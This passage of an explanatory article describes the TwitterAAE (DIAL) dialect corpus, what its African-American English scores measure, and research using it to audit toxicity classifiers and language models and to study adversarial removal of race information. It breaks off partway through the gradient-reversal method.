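# The TwitterAAE (DIAL) dialect corpus in research on bias and concept erasure

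## How the corpus was built and what its labels measure

TwitterAAE is a corpus of 59.2 million tweets that people in the United States posted in 2013. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) released it in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, along with a statistical model that scores how closely each tweet resembles African-American English. Researchers use the corpus mainly to audit language software for bias and to study concept erasure. In audits, they compare the software's error rates on tweets with different scores. In concept erasure, they try to change a text model's representations (the vectors of numbers it computes from a text before making a prediction) so that nobody can predict a chosen attribute from them. That attribute is usually the author's race, which the corpus doesn't record, so researchers use the score as a proxy. The conclusions that either kind of study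 can support depend on what the score measures.

### African-American English

African-American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English with its own grammar, sound patterns and vocabulary. Many but not all African Americans speak it, as do some people who are not African American. Linguists compare it with Standard American English (SAE), the mainstream variety. Some of the clearest differences are in the verbs. Habitual "be" marks something that happens repeatedly. *Twitter Universal Dependency Parsing for African-American and Mainstream American English* (Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor, 2018) gives the example "fees be looking upside my head", which means that the fees keep coming. Completive "done", as in "I done let alot of time pass by", stresses that the action is finished. AAE speakers can also leave out "is" or "are" where SAE requires it, so "he woke" means "he is woke".

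ORAAL's *What is African American Language?*, a reference page at the University of Oregon, lists many names for African American English (AAE), including Black English, AAVE and Ebonics. In *Investigating Morphosyntactic Variation in African American English on Twitter*, Masis, Eggleston and colleagues describe how AAE varies by region, style and generation, and blame early research for the myth that it is the same everywhere.

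For most of its history AAE existed mainly in speech, while developers built their language tools from edited, mainstream writing. Such text gives a parser (a program that works out the grammar of a sentence) few examples of "done" as an auxiliary verb. Similarly, a program that learns to identify languages by their letter sequences will find few in an encyclopedia that resemble "iont" (I don't) or "talmbout" (talking about). The resulting errors affect any use of the output. In *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) describe an analyst who discards every tweet that the software classifies as a foreign language and then measures public opinion from the rest.

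### From location to dialect score

Twitter users rarely state their race, and many use names that are clearly not real, so race can't be guessed from names. Earlier collections of AAE tweets relied on keyword searches, which find only the words researchers thought to look for. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor instead started with the locations tweets were posted from.

Their archive, a sample of the public Twitter stream, held 16 billion tweets from 2013. About 90 million of these had coordinates that matched a Census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 people. To keep the text close to everyday conversation, they dropped retweets, tweets with three or more hashtags, tweets containing "http", "follow" or "mention", and all tweets by users with 1,000 or more followers. That left the 59.2 million tweets, by 2.8 million users.

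For each tweet, Blodgett et al. (2016) used the Census Bureau's 2013 American Community Survey to look up four percentages for the block group it was sent from: the shares of residents who were non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic Black, Hispanic of any race, and Asian. They then averaged these over all of a user's tweets. Someone who sends half their tweets from an area that is 80% Black and half from one that is 20% Black gets a value of 0.5 for the Black category.

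The team first tried to link places to language with a seed list of the 100 words whose users' locations had the highest average African-American share. They then collected the users who included such words in at least a fifth of their tweets. This produced 41,774 users, but the cut-offs were arbitrary, and the method missed people who used the dialect only occasionally. It also could not distinguish between tweets by the same user.

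The final model is a mixed-membership model that gives each of the four categories its own probability distribution over a vocabulary of 191,873 words. Each tweet has its own mixture of the four categories, so the same person can write differently from tweet to tweet. The mixture is drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution, the standard choice for proportions that add up to one, centred on the user's Census vector. A parameter, α, sets how tightly the draws cluster around that vector. To produce a word, the model picks a category from the tweet's mixture and then a word from that category's distribution.

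Fitting the model means working backwards from the words to the categories. Blodgett and colleagues used Gibbs sampling, a procedure that goes through the corpus word by word and reassigns each one to a category at random, with probabilities that depend on where all the other words currently sit. For a word *w* in one of a user's tweets, the probability of category *k* is proportional to the product of two fractions:

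$$P(k) \propto \frac{C_k(w) + \beta/V}{C_k + \beta} \times \frac{n_k + \alpha\,\pi_k}{n + \alpha}$$

The left-hand fraction measures how common the word is within category *k* across the corpus. *C<sub>k</sub>*(*w*) counts the word's other appearances in that category, *C<sub>k</sub>* counts all other words in it, and β is a smoothing constant spread over the *V* words of the vocabulary. The right-hand fraction combines the rest of the tweet with the user's neighbourhood. The tweet has *n* other words, of which *n<sub>k</sub>* are assigned to category *k*, and π<sub>k</sub> is the user's Census value for that category. The team set α to 10, ran 300 passes over 586 million words and averaged the last 50 passes.

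In an example with invented numbers, nine words of a ten-word tweet already have a category, six of them African-American (AA), two white and one other. The user's Census vector is 0.3 AA and 0.6 white, and the tenth word is 20 times as likely under the AA distribution as under the white one. The right-hand numerator is 6 + 10 × 0.3 = 9 for AA and 2 + 10 × 0.6 = 8 for white. The denominators are equal and cancel, so the odds of AA over white for the tenth word are 20 × 9/8, or 22.5 to 1. The wording here outweighs the neighbourhood, which on its own favoured white by 2 to 1.

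A tweet can get a high AA score because of its author's neighbourhood rather than its words. With α at 10, the neighbourhood counts as much as ten extra words, and the average tweet in the team's samples had 9.4. If a user with a Census value of 0.9 AA posts two words that are equally common in all four distributions, the tweet's expected AA share is 0.9, entirely because of the neighbourhood. Blodgett and O'Connor acknowledge that a high score can come from either this demographic prior or distinctive vocabulary. High scores due to the prior are probably not rare, since 41.7% of the tweets they class as AA-aligned have five words or fewer.

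A score for new text measures wording more purely, because the code the team released, slanglab's *twitteraae*, uses only the words of a tweet, not where it came from. It gives "hello there" 0.17 for AA and 0.33 for white, and "af af af", an online abbreviation for an expletive used as an intensifier, 0.84 for AA.

The choice of α has no clear justification, and Blodgett and colleagues called it an inherently difficult problem. With α set to 10, users' AA scores correlate at roughly 0.8 with the AA share of their neighbourhoods. Raising α would raise this correlation, so it reflects the choice of α more than the quality of the labels.

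Users' "Asian" scores correlate at just 0.29 with the Asian share of their neighbourhoods, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the other three categories. An early version of the model with only two classes, AA and everything else, put Spanish words under AA. With four categories, Spanish words moved to "Asian", along with other foreign languages, rather than to "Hispanic". Blodgett and colleagues concluded that "Asian" works at least partly as a background topic, collecting words that don't fit the other categories. A category's name therefore may not describe its contents, and slanglab recommends using only the AA and white scores.

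### Thresholds, names and sizes

Blodgett and colleagues kept users whose words were at least 80% AA by the model's estimate and less than 5% Hispanic and Asian combined, and used a parallel rule to select white-aligned users. This gave an AA-aligned set of 830,000 tweets (1.4% of the corpus) and a white-aligned set of 7.3 million (12.3%). Most later work applies the 80% cut to single tweets instead, as Blodgett and O'Connor did in 2017. The difference matters a little because selecting by user also brings in tweets that show little dialect and would not score high on their own.

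Papers report different sizes for the corpus, often because they count different things. The balanced datasets that Elazar and Goldberg (2018) drew from it in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* have 166,000 training tweets. Papers also disagree about the size of the full corpus. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, put it at 56 million tweets, as do Masis, Eggleston and colleagues (2023), from the laboratory that produced the corpus, in *Tw4Yr Filters*. Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor put it at 60.8 million and don't explain the difference. Removing duplicates or counting at different stages of cleaning could produce a gap this large, but this is a guess.

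The corpus and the datasets made from it have several names. The name TwitterAAE comes from the project's web address. Sap and colleagues call the corpus DEMOGRAPHIC16. Elazar and Goldberg call it DIAL, for "dialectal tweets", but below, DIAL means only the balanced datasets they made from it, in which each tweet has a race label and a task label (its sentiment, or whether it mentions another user). Later fairness benchmarks use the sentiment version of DIAL under the name Moji, after DeepMoji, a model trained to predict emoji, which turns the tweets into vectors. The dataset card for LabHC's *The Moji dataset* credits the data directly to the 2016 paper, so readers may not notice that datasets with different names contain the same tweets.

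Because of Twitter's terms of service, Blodgett and colleagues offered the two user-based sets as message IDs. Other researchers had to use the IDs to fetch the text, and they cannot fetch deleted tweets. The trained model is easier to obtain because slanglab's GitHub repository contains the vocabulary, the word counts and a scoring script for Python 2.7. The lab has also built a larger successor, Twitter4Years, with about 227 million tweets from May 2011 to April 2015. Masis, Eggleston and colleagues report that it contains 92.8% of the 2016 corpus.

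### Does AA-aligned text contain AAE?

Blodgett and colleagues built the model without specifying any features of grammar or pronunciation, so they could test it against features that linguists had already described. This test is the best evidence that the AA category captures a dialect.

They began with 31 spellings that earlier studies had tied to AAE pronunciation. For each, they computed how much more likely the word was under the AA distribution than under the rest. The ratio was at least 1 for 30 of the 31, and at least 100 for 13 of them. "Sholl" (sure) had a ratio of about 1,800 and "iont" about 930. The exception was "brotha", which seems to have entered general use.

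For grammar they searched the two user-based sets for sequences of words and parts of speech.

| Construction | Example | Frequency in AA-aligned text relative to white-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | I be tripping bruh | 11.9 times |
| Future "gone" | Then she gon be single Af | 14.3 times |
| Completive "done" | I done laughed so hard that I'm weak | 8.7 times |

These results show that AAE features are concentrated in the tweets the model scores as AAE. They don't show how much AAE the model misses, for instance when a speaker uses conventional spelling, or how much of what it selects is AAE. The second question is a concern for the customary 80% cutoff, which begins just past the scores where the three constructions are most common. When Blodgett and colleagues sorted tweets by AA score, all three became more frequent up to scores of 0.7 to 0.8, then rarer. The team suggested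 this may be because high-scoring tweets are shorter (7.1 words on average in the top tenth of the scale), which leaves less room for such constructions.

The same pattern is stronger when the model is applied to text from outside Twitter. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used it to find AAE in C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models, then had three native speakers with some training in linguistics judge a sample of over a thousand texts. The annotators found AAE features in 44.7% of texts that scored between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those that scored above 0.9. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms or the names of artists such as Lil Wayne, which share vocabulary with AAE tweets but have almost no grammar. Deas and colleagues caution that a model fitted to tweets may not carry over to other text, so these percentages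 are weak evidence about TwitterAAE itself. But the errors do show that the model, which counts words, can label text as AAE based on vocabulary alone.

The white-aligned text is informal Twitter English from mostly white neighbourhoods, although many papers label it SAE. Comparing it with the AA-aligned text therefore means comparing two kinds of casual writing. Of the words that the model ties most strongly to the white category, 58.2% are missing from a dictionary of over 600,000 entries, compared with 79.1% for the AA category.

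### Dialect score as a proxy for race

Many users of TwitterAAE treat its dialect score as a proxy label for race, meaning that the score stands in for a race nobody observed. Blodgett and colleagues were wary of this from the start. They wrote that even the Census vector could be read as the probability of a user's race only under "strong assumptions", and they preferred to treat it as a rough proxy for the author's likely demographics and neighbourhood. Elazar and Goldberg mistakenly describe the dialect score as confidence in the author's race. According to slanglab's notes to the code, the score estimates what proportion of the words come from a demographically associated variety.

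Tweets from people who have stated their race show how rough the proxy is. For *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text*, Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar (2018) surveyed Twitter users and collected 5.4 million of their tweets. Sap and colleagues, who acknowledge using AAE as a proxy for race, scored tweets from this survey with the 2016 model. The AA score had a correlation of 0.21 with self-reported African-American race, which corresponds to about 4% of the variance. The correlation is statistically significant, and some weakness is expected because a single tweet is limited evidence about its author and only 374 of the roughly 4,100 participants were African American. Even so, it is far too weak to assign a race to the author of a given tweet.

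Pooling many tweets per person helps predict that person's race. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar trained classifiers on TwitterAAE and tested them on their survey participants. They report AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance. For African-American users, a classifier trained on TwitterAAE's users reached 0.729, and one trained on its individual tweets, with predictions averaged for each person, reached 0.802. Classifiers trained on a far smaller dataset, using the words of people who had reported their own race, reached 0.866, and up to 0.884 with other features and surnames added.

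In the same experiment, the user-level classifiers had an average AUC of 0.970 on held-out users from TwitterAAE itself. They predicted the corpus's labels much better than they predicted race. A model that recovers "race" from these tweets with high accuracy may therefore be much less accurate at predicting users' actual race.

Some of the error in the labels comes from geography. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar object that Census figures go out of date, that Twitter users don't represent the population, that users who share their location don't represent Twitter users, and that people tweet away from home. Blodgett and colleagues had anticipated the objection about location-sharing, but thought it was still reasonable to compare racial groups within that sample. This seems fair for comparing dialects, but it is less help to someone who wants to know a particular user's race.

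The labels also depend on language. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar note that AAE use is associated with lower income and education, so an African-American professional who tweets in mainstream English is likely to score low. People of different races also differ in the topics they write about, such as sport, and a model of word frequencies cannot separate topic from dialect. The model allows a user's tweets to differ so that it can accommodate people who move between varieties, but the 80% threshold, applied to each user, excludes most of those people. The users who remain are those whose language is most distinctive of each group, so a classifier will separate them more easily than Black and white Twitter users in general.

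The link is much stronger at the level of places. In slides on a later study by the same laboratory, Masis and Eggleston report that a score built from AAE grammatical features correlates at 0.79 with the relative size of the local African-American population. This supports TwitterAAE's premise that use of the dialect varies with local demographics. It does not validate the individual labels, because a strong correlation between areas is compatible with a weak one between people.

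In *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP*, Field, Waseem and colleagues (2021) reviewed 79 papers on race in natural language processing, nine of which used this corpus or its model. They argue that race has several dimensions, including how people identify themselves and how others see them, and that there are no ground-truth categories for a label to match. None of the three data sources the field used most captured self-identified race. They write that TwitterAAE is "explicitly not intended to infer race". Blodgett, who led the work on the corpus, is one of the survey's four authors.

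One defense of the labels is that they are sound measures of wording, provided people use them only that way. Blodgett and O'Connor hesitate even to call their two sets "AAE" and "SAE", because they are simply language models that correlate with demographics. That may be enough for an audit. Software that cannot handle "he woke" fails anyone who types it, so the test requires no assumption about the author. Field and colleagues accept the corpus as a starting point for measuring gaps in how software handles different wording. But they argue that it cannot show how well a system serves people of different races, because that requires text those people are known to have written.

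## Audits of language tools and toxicity classifiers

Blodgett and colleagues ran the first audits in the paper that introduced the corpus. The open-source language identifier langid.py classified 13.2% of AA-aligned tweets as non-English, against 7.6% of white-aligned ones, and Twitter's own identifier had a similar gap. The team read 300 of the rejected tweets and found only three that were clearly in another language. They then combined langid.py with their dialect model, so that a tweet rejected by langid.py still counts as English if the model assigns at least 90% of it to the AA, Hispanic and white categories together. On tweets with AA scores above 0.8, this raised recall (the share of English tweets that the tool recognizes as English) from 80.1% to 99.5%. That result is almost guaranteed, because an AA score above 0.8 nearly meets the 90% threshold by itself. The gain of about 5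 points on an unselected sample is better evidence. The team also tested Google's parser SyntaxNet, which recovered 64.0% of the grammatical relations that an annotator had marked in AA-aligned tweets and 80.4% of those in white-aligned ones. They used only 100 tweets per group, but the gap is nearly five times its standard error.

AA-aligned tweets tend to be short, and the language of short texts is hard to identify, so length could explain part of the gap in how often identifiers recognize tweets as English. Blodgett and O'Connor therefore compared tweets of similar length, using 20,000 tweets and four identifiers. For tweets of five words or fewer, the gap ranged from 2.8 points for langid.py to 19.7 for Twitter's identifier. Twitter's identifier recognized 54.0% of these AA-aligned tweets as English, compared with 73.7% of the white-aligned ones. Using it to select English tweets would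 undercount AA-aligned opinions in very short tweets by 27% relative to white-aligned ones. For tweets of more than 15 words, no gap exceeded 3.6 points, and Twitter's identifier did slightly better on AA-aligned text.

In a 2018 follow-up on parsing, Blodgett and colleagues annotated 250 tweets from each group and found accuracy gaps of 5.9 to 15.7 points, depending on the parser and its training. Replacing a general part-of-speech tagger with one built for Twitter cut one parser's gap from 14.0 points to 5.9. The team then added word vectors trained on tweets and artificial training sentences with AAE features. Accuracy rose for both groups, but more for the white-aligned tweets, so the gap widened to 8.2 points. However, *Cross-Dialect Social Media Dependency Parsing for Social Scientific Entity Attribute Analysis* (Eggleston and O'Connor, 2022) reported a parser with both higher accuracy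 and less disparity.

### Toxicity classifiers

Errors in toxicity classifiers can harm writers more directly, because platforms use these classifiers to find and remove hateful or abusive posts. Sap and colleagues report that Perspective, a widely used classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%, though AAE speakers can use the first sentence to mean the second.

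To find out where such errors come from, Sap and colleagues examined two sets of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. The Davidson dataset (2017) has about 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The Founta dataset (2018) has about 100,000, labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Tweets' AA scores correlated with the "offensive" label in the Davidson dataset at 0.42 and with the "abusive" label in the Founta dataset at 0.35. Correlations with the hate labels were much weaker, at −0.06 in the Davidson dataset and 0.14 in the Founta dataset.

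The team then trained a neural classifier on each dataset. The Davidson classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, against 9.0% of white-aligned ones. The Founta classifier wrongly flagged 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive. The Davidson classifier also labelled 7.9% of offensive or hateful white-aligned tweets as harmless, against 1.1% for AAE. The 46.3% figure is probably imprecise, because Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, divided the same data in the same way and found only 49 AAE tweets in the test portion that raters had considered harmless.

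The gap also appeared in tweets outside the labelled datasets. On TwitterAAE, the Davidson classifier rated AAE tweets 38.7% likely to be offensive on average, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. On tweets by survey participants who stated their race, the averages were 20.0% for African-American authors and 13.5% for white authors.

Sap and colleagues suspected that raters had misjudged AAE because they saw each tweet without context. To test this, they had separate groups of online workers rate 1,351 tweets under three conditions. The control group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw the tweet's inferred dialect and was told to treat it as a proxy for the author's race. A third was asked to consider the author's likely race. Five workers per condition judged whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could offend anyone. The team scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as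 0.5 and "yes" as 1.

For AAE tweets, the mean rating of whether a tweet could offend anyone fell from 0.55 in the control group to 0.44 in both other groups. Workers' ratings of whether the tweets offended them personally fell significantly only when they considered race, from 0.33 to 0.25. Information about dialect thus changed what raters thought others might find offensive more than their own reactions. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have given lower ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that toxicity labels depend on what raters know about a tweet, but it can't establish which ratings are correct.

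Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found similar gaps with a simpler method and more data. They trained a logistic regression on counts of words and short phrases from each of five datasets, including the two above. They expected any bias to come mainly from the training data rather than the type of classifier. For each group of TwitterAAE users, they drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets and averaged the share that each classifier flagged.

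The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset flagged 17.3% of AA-aligned tweets as offensive and 4.9% as hate speech, compared with 6.5% and 1.9% of white-aligned tweets. The one trained on the Founta dataset flagged 17.8% of AA-aligned tweets as abusive, compared with 8.0% of white-aligned tweets. Across all five datasets, AA-aligned tweets had significantly higher rates in nine of eleven comparisons. Feminist and anti-racism activists labeled one dataset, but the classifier trained on it still flagged 2.3% of AA-aligned tweets as sexist, compared with 1.2% of white-aligned tweets. The significance tests add little information, since with 1,000 resamples even a tiny difference will be statistically significant, but most of these gaps are large.

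### Shared vocabulary and true rates

The dialect score and the toxicity prediction both depend on a tweet's words. If the same word raises both, a classifier will flag high-scoring tweets more often simply because of how researchers selected them. Davidson and colleagues raise this objection to their own study. The n-word spelled with a final "-a" appears in about 2.25% of their AA-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones, and "b*tch" in 1.7% and 0.5%. They also acknowledge that the two groups might differ in their true rates of abuse, which would explain some of the difference in flagging. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another.

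As a partial test, Davidson and colleagues repeated their comparison using only tweets containing one of the two words. The table gives the rate for AA-aligned tweets divided by the rate for white-aligned tweets, so 1 means no gap.

| Training data and label | All tweets | Tweets with the n-word ("-a") | Tweets with "b*tch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson dataset, hate speech | 2.57 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
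| Davidson dataset, offensive | 2.65 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Founta dataset, hateful | 1.81 | 0.98 | 2.73 |
| Founta dataset, abusive | 2.24 | 1.30 | 0.96 |

Most gaps shrink and some reverse, but one grows. Each classifier gave one of the two labels to about 99% or more of the tweets with either word, whichever group they came from, so the remaining gaps in these tweets are differences in which label they got.

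This supports the objection, but two words can't explain most of the original gap. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset flagged 22.2% of all AA-aligned tweets as offensive or hateful, compared with 8.4% of white-aligned tweets, a difference of 13.8 points. The groups' different use of the two words could account for at most 3.3 of those points. Other shared words could account for more of the gap, but Davidson and colleagues didn't examine which words influenced the classifiers.

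Shared vocabulary does not make the classifiers fair. Davidson and colleagues note that African Americans typically use the "-a" form innocuously, and its spelling reflects an AAE pronunciation. A classifier that flags nearly every use of the word will make more mistakes about people who use it this way, because their dialect overlaps with "toxic" vocabulary.

The survey data avoid the problem with the dialect score because the Twitter users reported their own race. The ratio of 1.5 is smaller than the same classifier's 2.1 on TwitterAAE. Some drop was likely, since many African Americans don't write most of their tweets in AAE. The survey result makes it unlikely that the gap comes only from how the dialect model selects tweets. It doesn't show whether the groups' true rates of toxicity differ, because nobody labelled the survey tweets for toxicity.

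Comparing false positives accounts for differences in true toxicity rates more directly, since it includes only tweets that raters considered harmless. But it relies on raters whose judgement is in doubt. If they wrongly labelled harmless AAE tweets as toxic, some of the classifier's mistakes count as correct, and Xia and colleagues argue that the measured error rates for AAE are then too low. To determine how much of the gap is error, researchers would need tweets by people of known race, labelled for toxicity by raters who understand the dialect and can see the conversation. None of these studies had such data.

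### Attempts at repair

The dialect score can also help correct a toxicity classifier. Xia and colleagues trained one alongside a second network, an adversary, that predicted from the classifier's representations whether a tweet was AAE. They trained the classifier both to detect toxicity and to reduce the adversary's accuracy to chance. They tested the classifier on labelled AAE tweets and on 20,000 AA-aligned tweets from TwitterAAE, all of which they assumed to be harmless.

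| Training data | Test tweets | Wrongly flagged before | Wrongly flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta dataset | Labelled AAE | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta dataset | TwitterAAE sample | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Davidson dataset | Labelled AAE | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Davidson dataset | TwitterAAE sample | 23.7% | 24.3% |

The rates are for the "abusive" label in the Founta data and the "offensive" label in the Davidson data. The method helped only with the first, and overall accuracy fell by about one point in both. Xia and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the Davidson test data having only 49 harmless AAE tweets, too few for a reliable estimate. The small sample can't be the whole explanation, because the error rate didn't improve on the much larger TwitterAAE sample either. A more likely cause is that raters had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in the Davidson test data as toxic. If the training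 data are similar, a classifier can hardly discard signs of AAE without also losing information it uses to detect toxicity. Even the improvements are hard to interpret, because these tests cover only AAE tweets, and a classifier that flagged fewer tweets from everyone would also produce lower rates.

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared automated debiasing methods with changing the labels, using the Founta dataset and RoBERTa, a stronger language model. One method trains the classifier together with a simpler model whose only input is the dialect scores, which encourages the classifier to rely on other information. Another keeps only the third of the training tweets that are hardest for the classifier, on the theory that easy examples encourage shortcuts.

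"Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection" used GPT-3 to rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. It changed a tweet's label from toxic to non-toxic if a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless. This affected 954 of 8,260 toxic AAE tweets. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average.

| Training method | Harmless AAE tweets wrongly flagged | African-American authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged |
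|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| With dialect-only model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Relabelled data | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Training on the hardest third reduced errors on AAE tweets but barely narrowed the gap between authors of different races, from 5.4 points to 5.3. Relabelling narrowed it to 3.7.

The advantage of relabelling is plausible but uncertain. The last two columns come from 12,000 survey tweets, perhaps a thousand of them by African-American authors. Training on a random third of the data also reduced the gap slightly, to 5.0 points. GPT-3 may also have removed real offence along with the dialect, for example when it changed a swear word to "like". Zhou and colleagues present relabelling as a proof of concept and warn against using GPT-3 translations in real systems. They recommend translations by people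 and toxicity labels from AAE speakers.

### Language models

Newer studies use TwitterAAE to test models that write text. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) prompted GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 27B to write tweets in AAE and compared them with 110,000 AA-aligned tweets, using programs that detect seven grammatical features. The human tweets omitted "is" or "are" 255 times per 10,000 sentences, compared with 98 times in Gemma's tweets. Gemma used completive "done" at almost exactly the human rate. The models also wrote imitation interviews, which often mentioned absent fathers, poverty and gang violence, though their tweets contained few such stereotypes.

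The human tweets are a demanding standard because the 80% threshold favours users with the most distinctive wording. Text with fewer AAE features than these tweets could still resemble what many other AAE speakers write.

In July 2026, a team from York University in Toronto and other institutions published *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, which tests whether models favour SAE when a user writes in AAE. Despite the title, the main tests measure which wording a model prefers, not whether it rewrites a user's text. The team took 17,479 tweets of at least ten words from TwitterAAE and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash translate them into SAE and then back into AAE. Three native AAE speakers checked 2,000 of the results. The paper describes the tweets as coming from African-American accounts, but this can't be established from the corpus.

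The team tested six open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, released in 2024 or 2025. First, they asked each model whether a tweet's sentiment was positive, negative or neutral. The label differed between the AAE and SAE versions for 15% of tweets with Gemma 3 and 53% with Llama 3.1. Translation errors could explain some of these differences, so to reduce their effect the team looked only at tweets that kept the same label when translated back into AAE and whose back-translation the native speakers had judged natural. The SAE version still got a different label for 13% to 48% of these tweets.

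For the second test, they split each tweet into a context and a continuation, and asked the model to choose between the AAE and SAE continuations. After an AAE context, four of the six models chose SAE more often, from 55% of the time for Llama 3.1 to 70% for Phi-3. DeepSeek-R1's distilled model chose each equally often, and Gemma 3 chose AAE 63% of the time. The results depend heavily on where the tweet is split. Phi-4 chose the AAE continuation 40.1% of the time with the team's preferred splitting method and 60.1% with another. The team attributes the difference to missing or repeated words that other splits leave where the two dialects meet, which lead models to avoid the mismatched option for reasons unrelated to dialect.

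They therefore give more weight to a score based on the probabilities that a model assigns to the two continuations:

$$\mathrm{LP} = \text{average of}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{SAE}\mid \text{SAE context})}{P(\text{AAE}\mid \text{SAE context})} + \log\frac{P(\text{SAE}\mid \text{AAE context})}{P(\text{AAE}\mid \text{AAE context})}\right]$$

A model that matches each context equally strongly scores zero, and a positive score means it leans towards SAE overall. All six models had positive scores under every split of the tweets. Scores were highest for tweets with constructions such as "ain't nobody", which suggests that grammar contributes to the preference. But the test also compares casual tweets with a language model's tidy translations. Unusual spellings are less predictable in any dialect, so white-aligned tweets might also produce positive scores when compared with their tidied versions.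 Without that comparison, the score can't separate a preference for SAE from a preference for conventional writing.

The team's remedy is activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs and needs no retraining. Xia and colleagues tried to remove information about dialect, whereas this method pushes the model towards AAE. For 7,000 pairs of tweets, the team recorded the activations at the end of the AAE context and the SAE context, and averaged the differences to get a "dialect direction" for each layer. To find the layers that mattered most, they added noise to the AAE words in 1,200 sentences and then restored the original activations one layer at a time. They chose the four layers where this did most to move the model towards the AAE continuation. At each of these layers *l*, they changed the activation *h* to

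$$h'_l = h_l + \beta\, w_l\, v_l$$

where *v<sub>l</sub>* is the dialect direction, *w<sub>l</sub>* gives more weight to the more important layers, and β sets the overall strength. They chose β for each model on 1,000 pairs and tested it on another 2,000.

Before steering, the models chose the AAE continuation after an AAE context 30% to 44% of the time, and afterwards 50% to 66%. Steering produced gains of 18 to 24 points, compared with only 6 to 12 for fine-tuning on matching continuations. The models' choices after SAE contexts changed by no more than three points. The LP score fell by only 7% to 21%, so most of the measured lean towards SAE remained. Steering also made Phi-3 noticeably worse at predicting SAE text, though the other models changed little.

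The most direct evidence comes from text the models generated. Three native speakers compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 AAE contexts without knowing which was which. They judged the steered version the better dialect match in 73.0% of cases and the unsteered one in 9.8%. They found exaggerated dialect in 5.1% of steered continuations and 35.2% of unsteered ones. The judges were members of the research team, so an outside panel would be a useful check, but the difference is large.

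## Recovering race after adversarial training

Xia and colleagues judged adversarial training mainly by whether their classifiers wrongly flagged fewer AAE tweets. This doesn't show how much information about dialect remains in the representations. Two years earlier, Elazar and Goldberg had built DIAL to measure this. They found that even when an adversary does no better than chance, a second network trained afterwards can still recover the race label.

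### Why a sentiment model encodes race

A neural text classifier has two parts. The encoder turns the text into a representation, which in this study is a vector of 300 numbers. The task classifier predicts a label, such as positive or negative sentiment, from this vector alone. Training adjusts both parts to make the predictions more accurate, but doesn't penalize the encoder for including information the task doesn't need.

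Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, show how much information a model can learn beyond its task. They trained one model to predict the age of a tweet's author, then trained a second network to use the first model's representations to identify which of 151 users had written each tweet. The second network was right 38.5% of the time, compared with 6.9% for always guessing the most common user.

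Elazar and Goldberg first looked for race in DeepMoji, the emoji-predicting model. A network given only DeepMoji's representations predicted the race label with 84.7% accuracy. However, some emoji are more common in one group than in the other, so group differences help a model predict emoji. To rule out this explanation, they needed a task statistically unrelated to the race label.

### The making of DIAL

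Elazar and Goldberg used tweets from TwitterAAE because they knew of no suitable public data for a sensitive task such as hiring or credit scoring, which they would have preferred. They took tweets with AA or white scores above 80%, and dropped duplicates and tweets of fewer than three words or symbols. They labelled each tweet's sentiment using a list of positive and negative emoji and emoticons, and discarded tweets that contained both kinds. They then deleted these emoji and emoticons, so a model had to infer the sentiment from the remaining text. For a second task, they labelled whether each tweet mentioned another user and deleted the mentions.

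They trained on 166,000 tweets and measured accuracy on a development set of 10,000. Both labels are balanced, so random guessing is right 50% of the time and knowing a tweet's sentiment doesn't help guess its race label.

The sentiment labels are noisy. For example, "I can't take Amanda seriously" is labeled positive because of its emoji. This helps explain why a model trained to predict sentiment reached only 67.4% accuracy, while models trained to predict mentions and the race label reached 81.2% and 83.9%.

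### Adversarial training step by step

Adversarial training adds a third network, the adversary. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The encoder, a recurrent network that reads a tweet word by word, produces a representation.
2. The task classifier predicts the sentiment from it and the adversary predicts the race label. Each prediction has a loss, a number that is larger the worse the prediction.
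3. The training procedure adjusts the task classifier and the adversary so that each reduces its own loss.
4. It adjusts the encoder to reduce the task classifier's loss but increase the adversary's.

The last step relies on a gradient-reversal layer, which Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) introduced in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* to help image classifiers work on new kinds of images. The layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes the representation forward unchanged, but when the adversary's gradient (the signal that indicates how to adjust the weights) comes back, the layer multiplies it by −λ. The encoder's weights θ therefore change as follows:

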